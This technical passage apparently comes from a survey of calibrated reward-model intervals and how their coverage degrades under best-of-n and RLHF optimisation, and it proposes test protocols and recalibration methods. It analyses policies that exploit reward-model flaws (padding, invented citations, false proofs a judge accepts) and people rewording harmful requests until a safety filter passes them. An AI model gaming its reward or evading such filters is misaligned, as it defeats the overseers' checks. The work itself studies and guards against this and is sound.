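This argument assumes that people rate a given text in the same way whichever policy wrote it. The assumption seems safe if the raters stay the same and don't know where a text came from. It holds even for a policy that learns to flatter its raters, because the label is the rating they give, whether or not flattery influenced it. But no method can guarantee exact conditional coverage and still give useful intervals, so real intervals can lose coverage under optimisation.

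### The worst case for best-of-n

Suppose the policy draws n independent responses to a prompt, and the interval misses the label of each with probability $\alpha$. Imagine that people rate all n. With probability $(1-\alpha)^n$, every label falls inside its interval, and then the label of the selected response does too, whichever response it is. Therefore

$$P(\text{selected label is covered}) \ge (1-\alpha)^n .$$

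Coverage that starts at 90% can fall to 66% at n = 4, 35% at n = 10 and 19% at n = 16. The bound also holds when the miss rate $a$ varies between prompts, because $(1-a)^n$ is convex in $a$, so its average over prompts is at least its value at the average miss rate.

Coverage falls to the bound if the text alone determines whether the interval misses and every missed response scores higher than every covered one. For example, suppose a tenth of the responses to each prompt contain an invented citation. The reward model gives these responses its highest scores and a high, narrow interval, but raters always rate them below it. The chance that at least one of 16 responses contains an invented citation is 81%, and best-of-16 then always selects one.

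In practice, coverage usually falls by less. If the misses come from disagreement among raters, no response is certain to be missed, so selection can't raise the miss rate as much. Selection also doesn't lower coverage if all the misses fall on one tenth of the prompts, because choosing between responses doesn't change the prompt.

A developer can estimate the loss from ordinary labelled responses. Rank each response by the share $u$ of the policy's responses to the same prompt that score below it, and let $c(u)$ be the coverage at that rank. The highest of n ranks has density $nu^{n-1}$, so

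$$\text{coverage under best-of-}n = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\, c(u)\, du .$$

Suppose the intervals miss 30% of labels in the top tenth of responses by score and 7.8% elsewhere, which gives 90% coverage overall. Best-of-16 picks from the top tenth 81% of the time, so its coverage is about 74%. Coverage after selection gets harder to estimate as n grows, because fewer labelled responses score as high as the selected ones. With n = 64, half of the selected responses come from the top 1.1% of the ranking, which contains only about 11 of every 1,000 labelled responses.

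Reinforcement learning has no sample count n, but the KL divergence from the starting policy gives a comparable limit. If the interval misses 10% of the responses to each prompt, a policy that produces only missed responses can have a KL divergence of just $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) from the starting policy. Beyond that divergence, marginal coverage guarantees nothing. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.8 nats for n = 16.

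Selection also lowers coverage in ordinary statistics. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) reports that nominal 90% intervals for house prices covered only 61.51% of the selected cases, while a method that accounted for the selection covered 91.43%. In *Confidence on the Focal*, Jin and Ren (2024) construct prediction sets with exact coverage for the selected cases under many selection rules, including picking the top K. These methods can restore the lost coverage when the developer knows the selection rule and has labelled data to which the rule also applies.

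### A Gaussian example

Let the true reward and the reward model's error both be standard normal and independent, and let the score be their sum. Assume the label is the true reward itself, as it would be with a gold reward model. Here are two intervals:

- **Score ± 1.645** contains the true reward whenever the error is between −1.645 and 1.645, which happens 90% of the time.
- **Half the score ± 1.16** uses the distribution of the true reward given the score. If the score is $s$, the true reward is normal with mean $s/2$ and standard deviation 0.71, so this interval covers 90% at every score.

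Both have 90% marginal coverage before selection, so a plain coverage test cannot tell them apart. They behave very differently under best-of-n:

| n | Average selected score | Average true reward | Coverage, score ± 1.645 | Coverage, half the score ± 1.16 | Worst case for any 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 85% | 90% | 66% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 69% | 90% | 19% |
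| 64 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 50% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 19% | 90% | 0% |

A high score comes partly from a good response and partly from an error that happens to raise the score. Here the two contribute equally on average, because true reward and error have the same variance. At a score of 3.3, the first interval runs from about 1.7 to 5.0, and the average true reward is at its lower end. When this interval misses, the true reward is nearly always below it. The second interval runs from 0.5 to 2.8.

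Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) gives the textbook example, in which someone measures several candidates with normal noise and reports the usual interval for the one with the highest measurement. That interval also contains the true value less often than its stated coverage.

Before optimisation, a developer could detect the problem by measuring coverage at different scores. The first interval covers 98% of labels at a score of 0 and 49% at a score of 3.3. But only 1% of ordinary responses score above 3.3, so a test with 400 labels would include about four such responses.

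Quantile regression on observed labels tends towards the second interval because it fits the quantiles of the label for a given input, rather than adding a margin to the score. For the same reason, given enough data, a reward model trained on ratings with squared error should already shrink its predictions towards the average.

The second interval has coverage given the score, though not given the full text, so selecting responses by score doesn't lower its coverage as long as the supply of responses is unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes that supply. Suppose training teaches the policy a style that adds 2 to the average error without changing the true reward. The relation between score and reward that the second interval depends on then no longer holds. Even with no selection, the second interval now covers 59% of labels and the first covers 36%.

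### Quantiles outside the training data

A quantile model that takes the full text as input could in principle detect the new style and lower its predictions. But it can learn to do so only from labelled responses in that style, and there may be none at the start of training.

The pinball loss is a sum over labelled examples, so it has no term for any other response. Far from the examples, the predicted quantiles depend on the form of the model and the details of training. Suppose a reward model has ratings from 0 to 4 for answers of 100 to 500 words, and longer answers within that range are better. Linear quantile heads on the number of words $L$ might fit these ratings well with

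$$\hat q_{0.05} = 0.5 + 0.004L, \qquad \hat q_{0.95} = 2 + 0.003L .$$

The interval is $[2.5, 3.5]$ at 500 words and $[4.5, 5.0]$ at 1,000 words, where clipping both ends to the scale's maximum of 4 leaves $[4, 4]$. The model therefore predicts a perfect rating with no uncertainty for a padded 1,000-word answer that raters might give a 2. A conformal correction of 0.2 at each end, measured on the shorter answers, would still leave $[4, 4]$ after clipping.

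More ratings of short answers would not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that once the policy has moved, an ordinary reward model fitted to the original responses is generally not the best one for the new responses, even with unlimited data. It interprets overoptimisation as covariate shift under a misspecified model. In the example, straight lines fit well between 100 and 500 words but badly beyond that. The paper's remedy is to reweight the training data by density ratios.

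Other estimators extrapolate differently, but the pinball loss doesn't make their intervals widen either. The nearest-neighbour method uses the closest training examples however far away they are, so if those all have a rating of 4, the interval has zero width. A neural network's intervals can widen or narrow, and a developer can't tell which without labels.

Pan and colleagues write that bin width in their quantile reward model "expands automatically" for responses whose rewards fall in low-density regions, and that these are the responses the model scores unreliably. This seems to confuse two kinds of density. A bin is wide where the predicted labels for one response are sparse, but not necessarily where the training data has few similar responses.

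The width also can't depend on the reward of a new response, because that reward isn't available to the model. After calibration, the number of bins is fixed and the width depends only on the predicted quantiles. If the model wrongly predicts that everyone will love a response, the interval is narrow. Pan and colleagues give the example of an answer that ignores a request for brevity and relies on bold formatting and buzzwords. The reward model scores it 20.0, against 8.0 for a concise and helpful answer. They expect the bad answer to get a wide interval, but a model trained on many long, formatted and highly rated answers could well give it a narrow one.

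Pan and colleagues' experiments don't establish whether intervals widen automatically on unfamiliar responses, because each test set came from the same dataset as the training and calibration data. They also acknowledge that severe distribution shift during policy optimisation may affect the method's reliability, which is hard to reconcile with automatic widening. Widths may still grow on some unfamiliar responses, and a developer could check by plotting width against error on responses from late in a training run.

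### Selection for low harm scores

For a safety classifier, the dangerous error is underestimating harm. A policy trained to get low harm scores, or a person who rewords a request until it passes, selects items whose harm the classifier underestimates. If the label is graded, such as severity from 0 to 3, the true labels that fall outside the interval are then mostly above it.

For a filter with a threshold, the worst case is the normal case. In best-of-n, coverage reaches its lower bound only if the missed responses happen to score highest. A filter misses a harmful item precisely when its score is below the threshold, so if any of n versions would pass, the one with the lowest score does. With a threshold that misses 5% of harmful items, and n independent versions of a request that all remain harmful, the chance that at least one passes is

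$$1 - 0.95^n ,$$

or 64% for n = 20. The person doesn't even need to see the scores, because they can simply try until something passes. In the earlier example, the threshold missed 32% of disguised requests, so five independent disguised versions would succeed 85% of the time. Real versions of one request are not independent, and some requests may never pass, so the actual rate could be considerably lower.

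A calibrated probability fails in the same way. Suppose 1,000 ordinary items have a calibrated harm score of 0.05, so 50 of them are harmful. If people then submit 500 harmful items reworded to get the same score, 550 of the 1,500 items are harmful, or 37%. A base-rate correction assumes that harmful items keep their old distribution of scores, but rewording changes that distribution.

### Gold reward models and overoptimisation

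The standard measurements of how optimisation affects reward come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels at many points of many runs would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy while recording the gold reward.

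The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fit the average gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two formulas and depend on the reward model. With the made-up values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the first formula gives a reward that peaks at 1 when the KL is 4 nats and falls to 0 at 16 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested its prediction at n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

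The Gaussian example cannot explain this fall. When the score is the true reward plus independent normal noise, the true reward can only rise with the score, though more slowly. Gao and colleagues conclude that something besides noise contributed, mainly responses moving outside the proxy's training distribution. Their example is length, which can indicate quality in the training data but stop doing so outside it. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers in other experiments.

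The experiment had no prediction intervals, so it did not measure coverage, but its results rule out some simple designs. An interval of fixed width around the proxy score must eventually miss most labels as the gap between the proxy score and the gold reward grows. Centring the interval on half the proxy score would only delay this, because the halved score keeps rising after the gold reward peaks and starts to fall.

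Other results bear on how to monitor a run:

- Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance.
- A policy with 6 billion parameters had almost the same gap between proxy and gold as one with 1.2 billion.
- Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score.
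- A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward reached at a given KL, so it acted like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on the training settings.

These results are from GPT-3 models in 2022, and the reference scores came from a gold model rather than from people. The proxies had the same architecture as the gold model, so they may have shared errors with it that people would have noticed.

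*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in algorithms that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward, the formula for reinforcement learning again fit well. Models with less capacity extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length, which makes the earlier example of linear heads more plausible.

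### Calibration under shift

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured calibration directly, though not under optimisation. They took a reward model trained on English summaries and translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. They measured both accuracy and calibration error on the model's choice between two responses.

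| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Changes in the responses did much more damage than changes in the prompts. This is a problem for RLHF, which changes the responses but usually keeps the prompts the same.

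LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced random words at increasing rates. With moderate corruption, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy corruption, confidence fell closer to accuracy, and calibration was better than on the original text. However, a model that gives about 50% to each of two unreadable responses is well calibrated without being useful. Moderate corruption seems more relevant to training, because a policy moves gradually from its starting point. But random corruption doesn't select for high scores, so optimisation could produce worse overconfidence at the same distance.

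They also tested a detector of unfamiliar responses based on an energy score, $-\log(e^{r} + e^{r'})$ for two responses with rewards $r$ and $r'$. Low energy is supposed to mean the text resembles the training data. The detector identified translated responses to English prompts with an AUROC of 73%, where 50% is chance. It looks unsuitable for an optimised policy. Higher rewards lower the energy by definition, so a policy that exploits the reward model would make its responses look more familiar.

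### Measurements during training

No study up to late 2026 appears to have tracked the coverage or CRPS of reward intervals against KL during optimisation. The closest is *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), which measured the calibration of a yes-or-no reward on a policy's own responses.

Their reward is a 26-billion-parameter judge's probability that a solution to a mathematics problem has the correct final answer. The judge doesn't see the reference answer. They calibrated the reward with 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then left it unchanged. They trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They labelled all 25,600 training responses by checking them against reference answers.

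The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy throughout the run, so the gap did not grow. The calibration error over the whole run was 7.4%, compared with 14.1% for a judge built on the same language model that read its score from ordinary token probabilities. Accuracy on a held-out benchmark rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about as much as with training on the reference answers.

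In a second run, on 1,758 problems that the initial policy mostly failed, the reward was too high, averaging 0.28 when only 17% of answers were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to a calibration fitted on problems of mixed difficulty, so the cause may be the change of prompts rather than optimisation. The share of wrong answers that the judge marked correct stayed at 9–10% over the 50 steps, some evidence that the policy was not learning to exploit the judge's errors.

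These results show that calibration can hold through a short run, but the test was mild. In the first run, the judge ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 96% of the time, which left little error to exploit. Helpfulness has no answer key and would probably be a harder test. The runs also used only one random seed and tested the company's own model. The gap is an average over all responses at each step, so it could stay flat while overestimates among the highest-scoring responses offset underestimates elsewhere.

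Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SetGRPO*, come close to testing conformal coverage during training. They score each group of responses twice with the same language-model grader and use the first scoring to build a conformal set meant to contain the training weights that the second would give. On separate groups, the sets covered 95% of the second scorings, as intended. They then kept the calibration fixed and rechecked their method at steps 0, 100, 250 and 500.

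However, the later checks reused the same response groups and updated only the policy's gradients. They show that the rule for accepting updates remained stable, but not that the sets would cover second scorings of newly written responses. Agreement between two scorings by one grader also does not show that a person would give a similar rating, since both scorings can share the same mistake.

### A test protocol for a training run

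A developer who claims that intervals stay calibrated under optimisation needs labels on responses from the optimised policy. The following test would provide them:

1. Before training, fix the intervals and define the label, including the rating scale and the number of raters.
2. Set aside at least 400 prompts that neither the reward model nor the policy will train on.
3. Save the policy at several distances from the start, for example at KL values of 0, 1, 3 and 10 nats and at the end of the run. For best-of-n, use n = 1, 4, 16 and 64 instead.
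4. At each point, generate one response to every prompt, or select one with best-of-n. Mix the responses from all points and have people rate them without knowing which point they came from.
5. For each point, report coverage, the share of labels below and above the interval, the average width, the average difference between label and prediction, and the CRPS.

Mixing the responses prevents a change in the raters' standards from looking like a change in coverage. The report should also give the average score at each point, because KL means different things for different methods.

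Optimisation against a reward should push labels below the interval, so total coverage can understate the change. A drop in coverage from 90% to 81% could mean that the share of labels below the interval has risen from 5% to 18% while the share above it has fallen from 5% to 1%. For harm scores, the relevant share is the one above the interval.

The developer also needs to measure coverage among the highest-scoring responses at each point, because further optimisation will favour responses like these. The top tenth of 400 responses contains only 40, which is too few. Scoring takes much less work than labelling, so the developer can generate several thousand more responses on further held-out prompts, score them all and label 360 more from the top tenth, bringing its total to 400 labels. The estimate of overall coverage should then give the top tenth a weight of one tenth, however many labels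 it has.

The average error, meaning the average difference between label and prediction, is often the earliest warning. In the Gaussian example, best-of-4 lowers the coverage of the first interval from 90% to 85%, a drop that is only just detectable with 400 labels, but it moves the average error from 0 to 0.7, about 17 times its standard error. Landesberg and Narayan use a test of this kind to decide whether a judge's calibration still applies to a new policy. Three policies passed, including one with a changed prompt, while a deliberately unhelpful policy failed because its true quality was 0.31 below the calibrated prediction. The test can't replace a coverage check, because the average error can be zero while the intervals are far too narrow.

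If coverage falls and the average width stays the same, the width gives no warning that the intervals are failing. If coverage holds only because the intervals have grown to span most of the scale, the score is no longer informative. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) can improve during a run just because the policy's responses become more alike, so the developer should compare it at each point with the CRPS of a constant forecast fitted to separate labels from that point.

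Labels from a stronger judge would make the test much cheaper, but the policy may exploit errors that the judge shares with the reward model. Having people rate a random subset of each sample would show whether the judge's labels are drifting from human ratings too. The developer should also keep the test labels out of any decision about which checkpoint to release, or collect new labels afterwards. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that using prediction sets to choose a policy undoes their coverage guarantee. Choosing the checkpoint with the best measured coverage would likewise inflate the reported coverage.

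## Recalibrating intervals as the policy changes

If optimisation lowers coverage, a developer can reweight the old labels, collect new ones, widen the intervals to allow for the worst case, or limit how far the policy moves. None of these options gives a useful guarantee for an unrestricted policy without new labels.

### Weighted conformal prediction

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adapts conformal prediction to the case where the new policy changes which responses occur but people rate any given text as before. The method weights each calibration response by its density ratio $w(x)$, which is the response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

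Let $E_1, \ldots, E_n$ be the calibration scores from CQR, and let $x$ be a new response. The normalised weights are

$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_\infty(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j) + w(x)},$$

and the correction is

$$Q(x) = \inf\Big\{ q : \sum_{i:\,E_i \le q} p_i(x) \ge 1-\alpha \Big\}.$$

The mass $p_\infty$ belongs to the new response, whose score is unknown, so the method treats that score as infinite. If $p_\infty$ exceeds $\alpha$, no finite correction is large enough and the interval is the whole rating scale. With equal weights, the formula reduces to ordinary CQR.

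Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration responses are padded with filler, and intervals with the ordinary correction miss the labels of half the padded responses but only 50 of the other 900. The miss rate is 10%. A new policy that pads half of its responses would raise the miss rate to 27.8%. The weights are 5 for padded responses and 5/9 for the rest, so a miss on a padded response counts nine times as much as a miss on an unpadded one. The method then raises $Q$ until the weighted miss rate falls to 10%.

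The proof adapts the rank argument. Each of the $n+1$ responses now has a probability of being the new one that is proportional to its weight, rather than equal for all of them. Tibshirani and colleagues call this property weighted exchangeability. Marginal coverage is then at least $1-\alpha$ at any sample size, provided that the density ratios are exact and the old policy could have produced any response the new one can produce.

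In the earlier Gaussian example, reweighting raises the coverage of the first interval under best-of-16 from 69% to 90% by increasing the margin at each end from 1.645 to about 2.3. The symmetric interval wastes width above the score, where few labels fall. Calibrating each end separately gives an interval from about 2.6 below the score to 0.1 above it, which is 2.7 points wide instead of 4.6.

### How quickly the weights concentrate

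Language-model policies have an unusual advantage here, because the developer can compute the density ratio. If the prompts still come from the same source,

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} .$$

A response with a log-probability of −300 under the old policy and −297 under the new one has a weight of $e^3$, or about 20. For best-of-n, a response that outscores a share $u$ of the policy's responses to the same prompt has a weight of $nu^{n-1}$. The probabilities must reflect the actual sampling settings. Many systems never sample the least likely tokens, so the old policy may give zero probability to a response that the new policy produces, and reweighting cannot correct for that.

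The larger problem is that a few calibration responses soon carry most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w^2]} .$$

For best-of-n, integrating $n^2u^{2n-2}$ over $u$ gives $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w^2] = n^2/(2n-1)$, which is 8.3 for n = 16. For any other policy, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w^2]$ equals the average weight of the new policy's own responses, and by Jensen's inequality this is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. Starting with 10,000 calibration responses:

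| New policy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 4,375 |
| Best-of-16 | about 1,200 |
| Best-of-64 | about 310 |
| KL of 1 nat | at most 3,679 |
| KL of 5 nats | at most 67 |
| KL of 10 nats | less than 1 |

With 67 effective responses, the standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets is roughly 3.6 percentage points. Many intervals also become too wide to be useful. If the calibration weights add up to about 10,000 and the target coverage is 90%, any new response with a weight above 1,111 gets an interval that spans the whole scale. That weight corresponds to a log-ratio of 7.0, which is the average for responses from a policy 7 nats away.

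Long responses easily reach such distances, since an average gain of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. Gan, Lu and colleagues describe the same "curse of horizon" in other reinforcement learning, where weights multiply at every step (*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, 2025). Their method combines a few observed rewards with a learned estimate of the later ones, so it is better suited to tasks with a reward at each step than to tasks where only the finished response is rated.

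A developer without access to the policies' probabilities has to estimate their ratio. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, warn that weighted conformal prediction can cover far too few labels when the ratio is estimated or has no upper limit. Estimation can also make guarantees harder to certify. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, a procedure had to certify both a maximum error rate and a minimum share of automatic answers after a shift. It certified 583 of 1,024 settings with exact weights but only 8 with estimated weights, and broke neither limit in either case.

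### Reweighting a summary of the response

A developer can make the weights less concentrated by computing them from a short summary of each response instead of its full text. Summarising responses never increases the KL divergence between two policies. If the policies differ only in phrasing, weights computed from a summary that ignores phrasing all equal 1.

Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, call their version Robust Weighted Conformal Inference. It converts each input into a structured state meant to explain the judge's errors, then reweights on those states. In their tests, when the model, response policy or topic changed, its coverage was closer to the stated level than that of the alternatives they compared.

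Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, adapted the method to training. A small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, reads eight responses to a problem and gives each one five marks of 0, 0.5 or 1:

- whether it can verify the answer independently
- whether the reasoning supports the answer
- whether the response meets the stated requirements
- how many of the other responses give the same answer
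- whether that answer has more support than any alternative

The five marks together are the judgement state $Z$, which has 243 possible values. A model made of decision trees is fitted on labelled responses to predict the label from $Z$. Its prediction errors on other labelled responses are the calibration scores. Lee and colleagues divide these errors by a factor that shrinks as the prediction approaches 0 or 1, so confident predictions get narrower intervals.

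At every later update, the current policy writes 768 fresh responses without labels. A domain classifier then learns to tell their states from those of the original labelled responses. If it gives a state a probability $\hat p(z)$ of coming from the current policy, the weight is

$$\hat w(z) = \frac{m_{\text{old}}}{m_{\text{new}}} \cdot \frac{\hat p(z)}{1-\hat p(z)},$$

where $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{new}}$ are the numbers of responses used to train the classifier. With equal numbers, a probability of 80% gives a weight of 4. People provide no further labels, but the fresh responses made up 29% of all the responses that Lee and colleagues budgeted for.

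*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) reweights using even simpler features, including the lengths of the prompt and response. In an experiment on medical answers that calibrated on easy questions and tested on hard ones, the reweighting brought coverage within groups closer to the target.

### When the summary misses the flaw

Reweighting states to correct for covariate shift works only if the distribution of labels for a given state stays roughly the same, even though the policy now writes different responses that end up in that state. A policy that exploits a flaw the state doesn't record breaks this assumption, and reweighting can then make the intervals worse.

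Suppose half of the original solutions are "verified" and half "unclear". The scorer predicts 0.95 for verified solutions, and 95% of them are correct. It predicts 0.5 for unclear ones, half of which are correct. If correct solutions are labelled 1 and incorrect ones 0, the error is 0.05 for a correct verified solution, 0.95 for an incorrect verified one and 0.5 for every unclear one. The 90% quantile of the errors is 0.5.

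The policy then learns a kind of false proof that the judge accepts. As a result, 95% of its solutions are verified, but 40% of those are wrong. The classifier detects only the increase in verified solutions and gives them more weight, so the 90% quantile falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and verified solutions get the interval $[0.9, 1]$. About 90% of labels would fall inside their intervals if the old relation between state and label still held, but the actual share is 57%. Checks on unlabelled responses would not reveal this drop in coverage.

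The two marks for agreement can become unreliable even without a deceptive proof. When a varied policy gives the same answer in most of eight attempts, the answer is more likely to be right. But training often makes a policy less varied, and it may then repeat the same wrong answer eight times. Lee and colleagues also calibrated on mathematics problems and trained without labels on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions from many subjects, so their calibration relies on a given state meaning the same thing in both.

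Coverage was measured only on a toy task. GPT-2-small chose one of ten words, and the label was a reward from 0.1 to 1 that depended on the word's rank under a hidden rule. The state consisted of five features of the chosen word, such as its frequency. The target was 90%, and coverage on unlabelled responses averaged 93.05% over all of training and three runs. The intervals were 0.36 wide on average. Seven other ways of turning the same kind of intervals into a training signal gave coverage between 92.6% and 94.4%.

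This is encouraging, but an average over ten epochs could hide a decline near the end. None of the runs used unweighted intervals, so it isn't clear whether reweighting helped. Lee and colleagues also capped the estimated weights at their 95th percentile. This keeps the weights stable but loses the exact guarantee, because the cap applies to the responses that have become much more common.

They report no coverage for the real tasks, where a 7-billion-parameter policy learned from a language-model judge. The calibration set had 768 responses to only 96 problems, so its errors were probably far from independent. Reference answers exist for MMLU-Pro, so measuring coverage would have required no new labelling.

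### Fresh labels during training

New labels from the current policy avoid any assumption about how the policy has changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the stated miss rate after every label. At step $t$, the method builds an interval with miss rate $\alpha_t$, observes the label, and sets

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

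where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the label and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.02, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.018, which widens the next interval. Each covered label raises it by 0.002.

Adding up the updates gives

$$\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1 = \gamma\Big(T\alpha - \sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{err}_t\Big).$$

The left side cannot grow without limit. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the interval becomes the whole scale, which cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty and the certain miss pushes it back down. The observed miss rate therefore satisfies

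$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T},$$

however the policy changes. In the example, the miss rate over 1,000 labels is within 4.6 percentage points of 10%, and over 10,000 labels it is within 0.5 points.

This guarantee applies only to average coverage over the long run, not to coverage at a particular checkpoint or for a particular kind of prompt. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the intervals erratic. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the miss rate over 1,000 labels is within 1 point of the target, but a single miss can move the next interval from 90% to 99% coverage. The best step size depends on how fast the data change, so *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds a procedure that tunes it as the data arrive.

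Optimisation tends to push labels below the interval, so a developer should update each end separately, with a target miss rate of 5% at each. The labelled responses must be a random sample of the policy's responses, not just the suspicious ones.

The main drawback is the amount of labelling. Ten labels per step over 1,000 steps come to 10,000 labels, or about 330 hours of work at two minutes each. Training also has to wait for each batch of labels or continue with an outdated correction.

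If the policy stays fixed between checkpoints, ordinary CQR on new labels gives a stronger guarantee. With 400 labels from the current checkpoint, on prompts used for nothing else, marginal coverage for that checkpoint averages at least 90% across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Repeating this for ten checkpoints would take 4,000 labels. The guarantee no longer holds once training resumes, so the method is better suited to deciding whether to release a model than to use during training.

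### Widening intervals for the worst case

A developer without new labels can start with wider intervals and hope they allow for any change in the policy. How much wider they must be depends on how the developer measures the change.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. Since "the label is inside the interval" is an event,

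$$\text{coverage under the new policy} \ge 1-\alpha-d_{\mathrm{TV}} .$$

If people rate a given text as before, a developer can estimate the distance between the old and new policies by averaging $\max(0, 1-w)$ over the old policy's responses. This average is stable because each term lies between 0 and 1. For best-of-4 the distance is 0.47, so the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 43%. The earlier worst-case calculation gave a higher guarantee of 66% because it used the fact that best-of-4 selects from independent draws.

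The calibration labels may come from several checkpoints. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* credits Barber and co-authors with a method for such data that fixes the weights in advance instead of estimating a density ratio. In their 2023 work on conformal prediction beyond exchangeability, they bound the loss of coverage. For independent data, the bound becomes

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha - 2\sum_{i=1}^n \tilde w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z_i, Z_{n+1}),$$

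where $\tilde w_i$ is the normalised weight of calibration point $i$. Suppose half of the labels come from an old checkpoint at a distance of 0.3 and half from a recent one at 0.02. With equal weights, the possible loss is 32 percentage points. Putting 95% of the weight on the recent labels reduces it to 6.8 points.

If the density ratio between the new and old policies is at most $R$, meaning no response is more than $R$ times as likely under the new policy, the miss rate can grow by at most a factor of $R$. Intervals with a miss rate of $\alpha/R$ under the old policy therefore keep the miss rate at or below $\alpha$ under the new one. For best-of-16, $R$ is 16, so guaranteeing 90% coverage after selection requires about 99.4% before it. That takes at least 159 calibration responses, and the intervals may be very wide.

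A limit on the KL divergence helps much less, because it restricts only the average log-ratio and so allows a rare response to become vastly more common. If the original miss rate is $a$, the new one can be any $q$ with

$$q\log\frac{q}{a} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-a} \le \mathrm{KL}.$$

To guarantee 90% coverage for every policy within 1 nat of KL divergence from the original, the miss rate under the original policy would have to be below two in a million, which takes about 570,000 calibration labels. The KL penalty in RLHF therefore does almost nothing by itself to guarantee coverage.

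### Uncertain group proportions

Worst-case widening is more practical when the change is mostly in the mix of prompts. *CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) counts how often each of several fixed groups occurs in the old and new data and computes a confidence interval for each group's share. It then combines the weighted conformal sets for every set of density ratios consistent with those intervals.

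Suppose medical prompts made up 100 of 1,000 old prompts and 500 of 1,000 new ones. The estimated ratio is 5, but with 95% confidence intervals for the two shares it could be anywhere from 3.9 to 6.5. The method includes a possible label if any ratio in that range would include it. To check a label, it needs only the upper or lower limit for each group, so it doesn't have to try every combination. The guarantee is

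$$P(Y \in C) \ge 1-\alpha-\delta-\tau-\kappa,$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that some confidence interval for a share is wrong, $\tau$ measures changes in the inputs within groups, and $\kappa$ measures changes in the labels for a given input. Unlabelled data cannot put an upper limit on either $\tau$ or $\kappa$. Since a policy in training changes how it writes within each topic, $\tau$ could be large.

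Shihab and Afrin tested the method on whether a language-model judge's verdict was correct, so each prediction set could contain one or two labels. They used 336 artificial changes in the data mix and 336 transfers between tasks, with a target of 90%.

| Shift and method | Average coverage | Cases below 90% | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, ordinary conformal | 95.4% | 44 | 1.65 |
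| Artificial, CS-WCP | 97.3% | 13 | 1.74 |
| Between tasks, ordinary conformal | 88.2% | 128 | 1.61 |
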